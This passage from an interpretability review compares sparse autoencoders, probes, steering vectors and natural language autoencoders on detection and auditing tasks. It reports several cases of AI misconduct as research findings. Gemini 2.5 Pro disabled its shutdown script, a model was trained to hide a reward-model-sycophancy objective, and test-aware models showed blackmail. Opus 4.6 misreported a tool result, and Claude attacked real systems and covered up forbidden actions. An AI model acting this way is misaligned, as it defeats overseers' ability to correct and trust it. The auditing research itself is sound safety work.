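Much of the SAE's weakness in detection came from using descriptions to choose the latent. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead, the SAE's score rose from 0.70 to 0.92. But a researcher who has those examples can also compute a difference of averages, which scored slightly higher and needs no SAE.

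The word-counting classifier scored 0.91, so most of these concepts were recognisable from vocabulary alone. AxBench is therefore weak evidence about concepts such as deception, which have no typical vocabulary.

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. It was also the clearest case in which a black-box method beat the alternatives, since it needs no access to the model's activations. Prompting is therefore the first method to try for getting a model to talk more about a subject.

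### Readable latents and useful ones

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more accurate labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, one for every combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by the latents' label scores. To measure steering, they applied AxBench's scoring to 100 latents per SAE, using five instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths and five others to test it.

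Kendall's rank coefficient between the rankings of SAEs by label quality and by steering performance was 0.30. The coefficient is the share of SAE pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token. It was −0.22 among those with about 520, but there were only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level, so that figure is compatible with zero. Half of the sparsity levels had 320 or more active latents, which is more than most researchers would choose, so the overall correlation may understate the link for ordinary SAEs. It was also calculated from averages for whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show how well one latent's label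 predicts that latent's effect.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53 percent compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, interpretability was no longer linked to steering. These results support Guo and colleagues' advice to choose latents by their effect on the output.

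Using individual neurons as features doesn't require training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested this approach in open models in November 2026. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked neurons for each task based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

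That combination makes sense because a detector has to get borderline cases right, and labelled examples help place the boundary. Steering needs a direction with the right effect, and a neuron's output vector is a direction the model uses. Neurons therefore look like a reasonable choice for someone who knows the concept but has no labels yet. For detection, they could also ask a language model to read the texts, or to label a few hundred of them and then train a probe on those labels.

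### A known concept that prompting could not handle

Prompting is a poor option when the instruction itself would spoil the experiment. Anthropic faced this problem while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Telling a model that it is not in a test could easily make it more suspicious.

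When Anthropic's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. Google DeepMind reports that the best vector came from a single contrastive pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it, despite the effort the field had put into them. The main black-box alternative is to write more realistic tests, which Google DeepMind considers very difficult in the long run.

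The vector still needed careful checking. Blackmail was one of the behaviours under study, and several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test without bringing out any blackmail. A researcher who checked only whether the model mentioned a test would have judged all the vectors equally successful. Steering can also cause bad behaviour as a side effect, so the 8 percent figure does not directly measure what the model would do in real use.

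### When nobody has named the concept

In 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues responded to the negative results on SAEs. They accepted that SAEs are often a poor way to act on known concepts, but argued that they are a powerful way to discover unknown ones. The disappointing benchmarks, they argued, had tested only how well SAEs act on known concepts.

Google DeepMind reached a similar view. Its examples of successful discovery include latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and signs that a model plans its words ahead. The researchers who found these latents were studying hallucinations and had not set out to look for them.

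However, this argument doesn't show that a method that fails at known tasks is good at discovery. The natural comparison for discovery is with other ways of generating hypotheses, such as having a language model read a few hundred transcripts and list what is odd about them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which reading the model's written reasoning was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown had priority, the model always complied, so the team ended the investigation without examining any activations.

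### The hidden-objective experiment

Discovery methods need tests in which the answer is known but hidden from the investigator. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built one by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

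The objective was a kind of sycophancy towards the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 preferences reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

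SAEs helped in this experiment, but the results don't show that they were necessary, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the documents. Marks and colleagues also found a behavioural method that doesn't need access to activations. The assistant wouldn't reveal its objective, but when they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, its output revealed information about the assistant's goals. This method requires control over the prompt format, which ordinary users often lack.

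Bricken and colleagues later gave the job to a language-model agent. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. In the successful case, the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 under a stricter condition, training both an NLA and an SAE only on general text, without the invented documents. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had no information about the original experiment. To succeed, the agent's report had to do more than list the model's odd habits; it had to establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

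| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| First-stage data only, with the invented documents | No gain, because search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the answer included chocolate, and read NLA explanations across the answer. Some explanations described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

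In the black-box comparison, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, so conversation was about as good for discovering them. The NLA did help explain why the model had these habits. A simple search for "reward model" in the right part of the training data found the documents almost at once. Agents did better with only that part than with all the data, because when they had everything they mostly searched the later stages of training, which they expected to be the source of the fault.

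Three design choices may have favoured the NLA. The NLA's two models started as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. Some explanations may reflect what the verbalizer had learned as well as what the activation contained. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, whereas an investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Finally, they extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, because the old rubric had undervalued reports based on such evidence.

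### Findings from real models

NLAs have also helped researchers investigate models that nobody had deliberately altered. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, NLA explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. These findings led them to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

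A script that compared the language of each training prompt with the language of its answer would have found those examples without an NLA, but someone would first have had to suspect a mismatch. The explanations made it much easier to suspect one.

In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, and a separate analysis with SAE features supported this. The explanations mentioned deception only at the wrongly reported answer, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A behavioural test could check whether the model relies on its own answer. If it does, it should repeat the tool's result more often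 on sums it can't do without the tool.

NLAs have the clearest advantage when a model doesn't say what it has recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any explanation did. More than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The measure is relative because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. It can also miss obvious cases, as on a blackmail test where the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected it.

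Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test takes much less compute. The researchers acknowledge that this might work too, but they prefer the NLA because the question could prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not reached earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but the experiments did not compare the two methods directly.

Asking a model trained to answer questions about activations is a compromise between a probe and an open-ended search. The investigator has to name a concept but doesn't need new labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned such models and found that small changes in the wording of a question could shift scores by 10 percent. The model can also guess from the question, so if an investigator asks whether an activation represents the user as Russian, a "yes" is weaker evidence than an explanation that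 mentions Russian unprompted.

Even an accurate explanation may not identify a cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* audited two publicly released NLAs and found that they can describe an influence on the model, but their descriptions don't indicate whether it changed the outcome. An investigator still has to change the prompt or the activation to find that out.

When an earlier version of the model is available, investigators can also compare individual neurons across the two versions. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with deliberately trained faults, including backdoors, and built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide the knowledge instead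 of removing it. Behavioural tests could find some of these faults, but they would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to include its trigger.

### Sycophancy by both routes

Suppose a company has trained a new version of an assistant and wants to know what has changed, but doesn't suspect any particular change. It gives the old and new versions the same 1,000 prompts. It then runs all 2,000 answers through a single language model with an SAE of 65,536 latents, so that the latents are comparable across versions. For each latent, the company counts how many of each version's answers activate it.

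One latent is active in 3 percent of the old answers and 9 percent of the new ones. If nothing had changed and all the latents were about that common, the expected number of latents with a difference at least this large would be about 0.001, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 3 to 5 percent would be almost no evidence of a real change, because about 1,500 latents would differ by that much by chance.

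The researchers read the passages that activate the latent. In many of them, the assistant praises a weak plan or drops a correct answer after the user objects. These passages suggest sycophancy, but the latent might only detect the phrase "you're right". So the researchers take questions that both versions answer correctly, have a simulated user disagree, and count how often each version gives in. If the new version gives in much more often, it has become more sycophantic, regardless of what the latent detects.

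The company should also show another language model 50 pairs of old and new answers and ask how they differ. Sycophancy is visible in text, so this could well find it for a few dollars. The SAE has a better chance of helping when the change is rare or spread over many answers, or when the readers don't think of it as a problem. An NLA might add an explanation, for example that the model represents the user as wanting approval, but it costs too much to run on every token.

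Once they have identified the problem, they no longer need the dictionary. They label each answer from the disagreement test by whether it keeps or abandons the correct claim. They then record the activations, average them over each answer and fit a linear probe. The training set must include cases where the user is right and the assistant properly corrects itself, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect any change of position. They also test the probe on praise for bad poems and business plans, which were not in its training data, to see whether it detects more than giving in on facts.

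They can then compare the probe with the original latent and with a language model that reads each answer. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 answers are sycophantic, and the probe catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 1,800 real cases and 980 false ones. If a language model then checks only those 2,780 answers, less than 3 percent of the total, the company gets most of the accuracy of having the model read every answer at a small fraction of the price.

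If the company wants to reduce sycophancy as well as detect it, AxBench suggests starting with an instruction in the system prompt. If that fails, the company can also use the labelled answers to compute a steering vector.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Much of the interpretability work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts. Both labs have since moved towards narrower problems, for partly different reasons.

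Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, it wrote that it regretted measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would let a researcher do. It learned more from practical tasks, such as the test on harmful prompts. The team also saw obstacles to explaining a network fully: dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, other parts of a model can compensate when a researcher removes one, and modern models work through long chains of reasoning and many tool calls.

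The team now starts with a task that gives objective feedback, tries the simplest methods first, and develops new ones only when those fail. It calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't say that others should abandon it, but it wants researchers to demonstrate its value on tasks too.

A year later, Anthropic's reasons had more to do with demand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes black-box monitoring less reliable. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover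 up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

Anthropic's argument supports looking inside models, but not necessarily decomposing them completely. It also limits how far the shutdown example generalises, because reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it down.

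Defenders of the older aim object to how researchers choose problems under the new approach. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, welcomes the change and says the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

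The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that people should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a score. It also warns that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts an investigator wants to monitor. The high rate of false statements in NLA explanations supports that warning. The first argument is less convincing, because a task can test understanding directly, as the hidden-objective experiment does.

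Lindsey's own team shows that a practical aim can leave room for exploration. According to Google DeepMind, the team values objective tasks as a final check but is wary of relying on them during the research. One project began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction that seemed to represent the assistant's character. This suggested a practical test of whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak.

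Cammarata disputes the premise that full understanding is out of reach. If a network's own neurons are readable, the failures of SAEs come from adding an unnecessary step, and researchers can study the network directly, with agents running the experiments at scale. The idea has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. By Google DeepMind's standard, performance on tasks is better evidence than this interest, and Shone and Dunlap's results for neurons on tasks were mixed.
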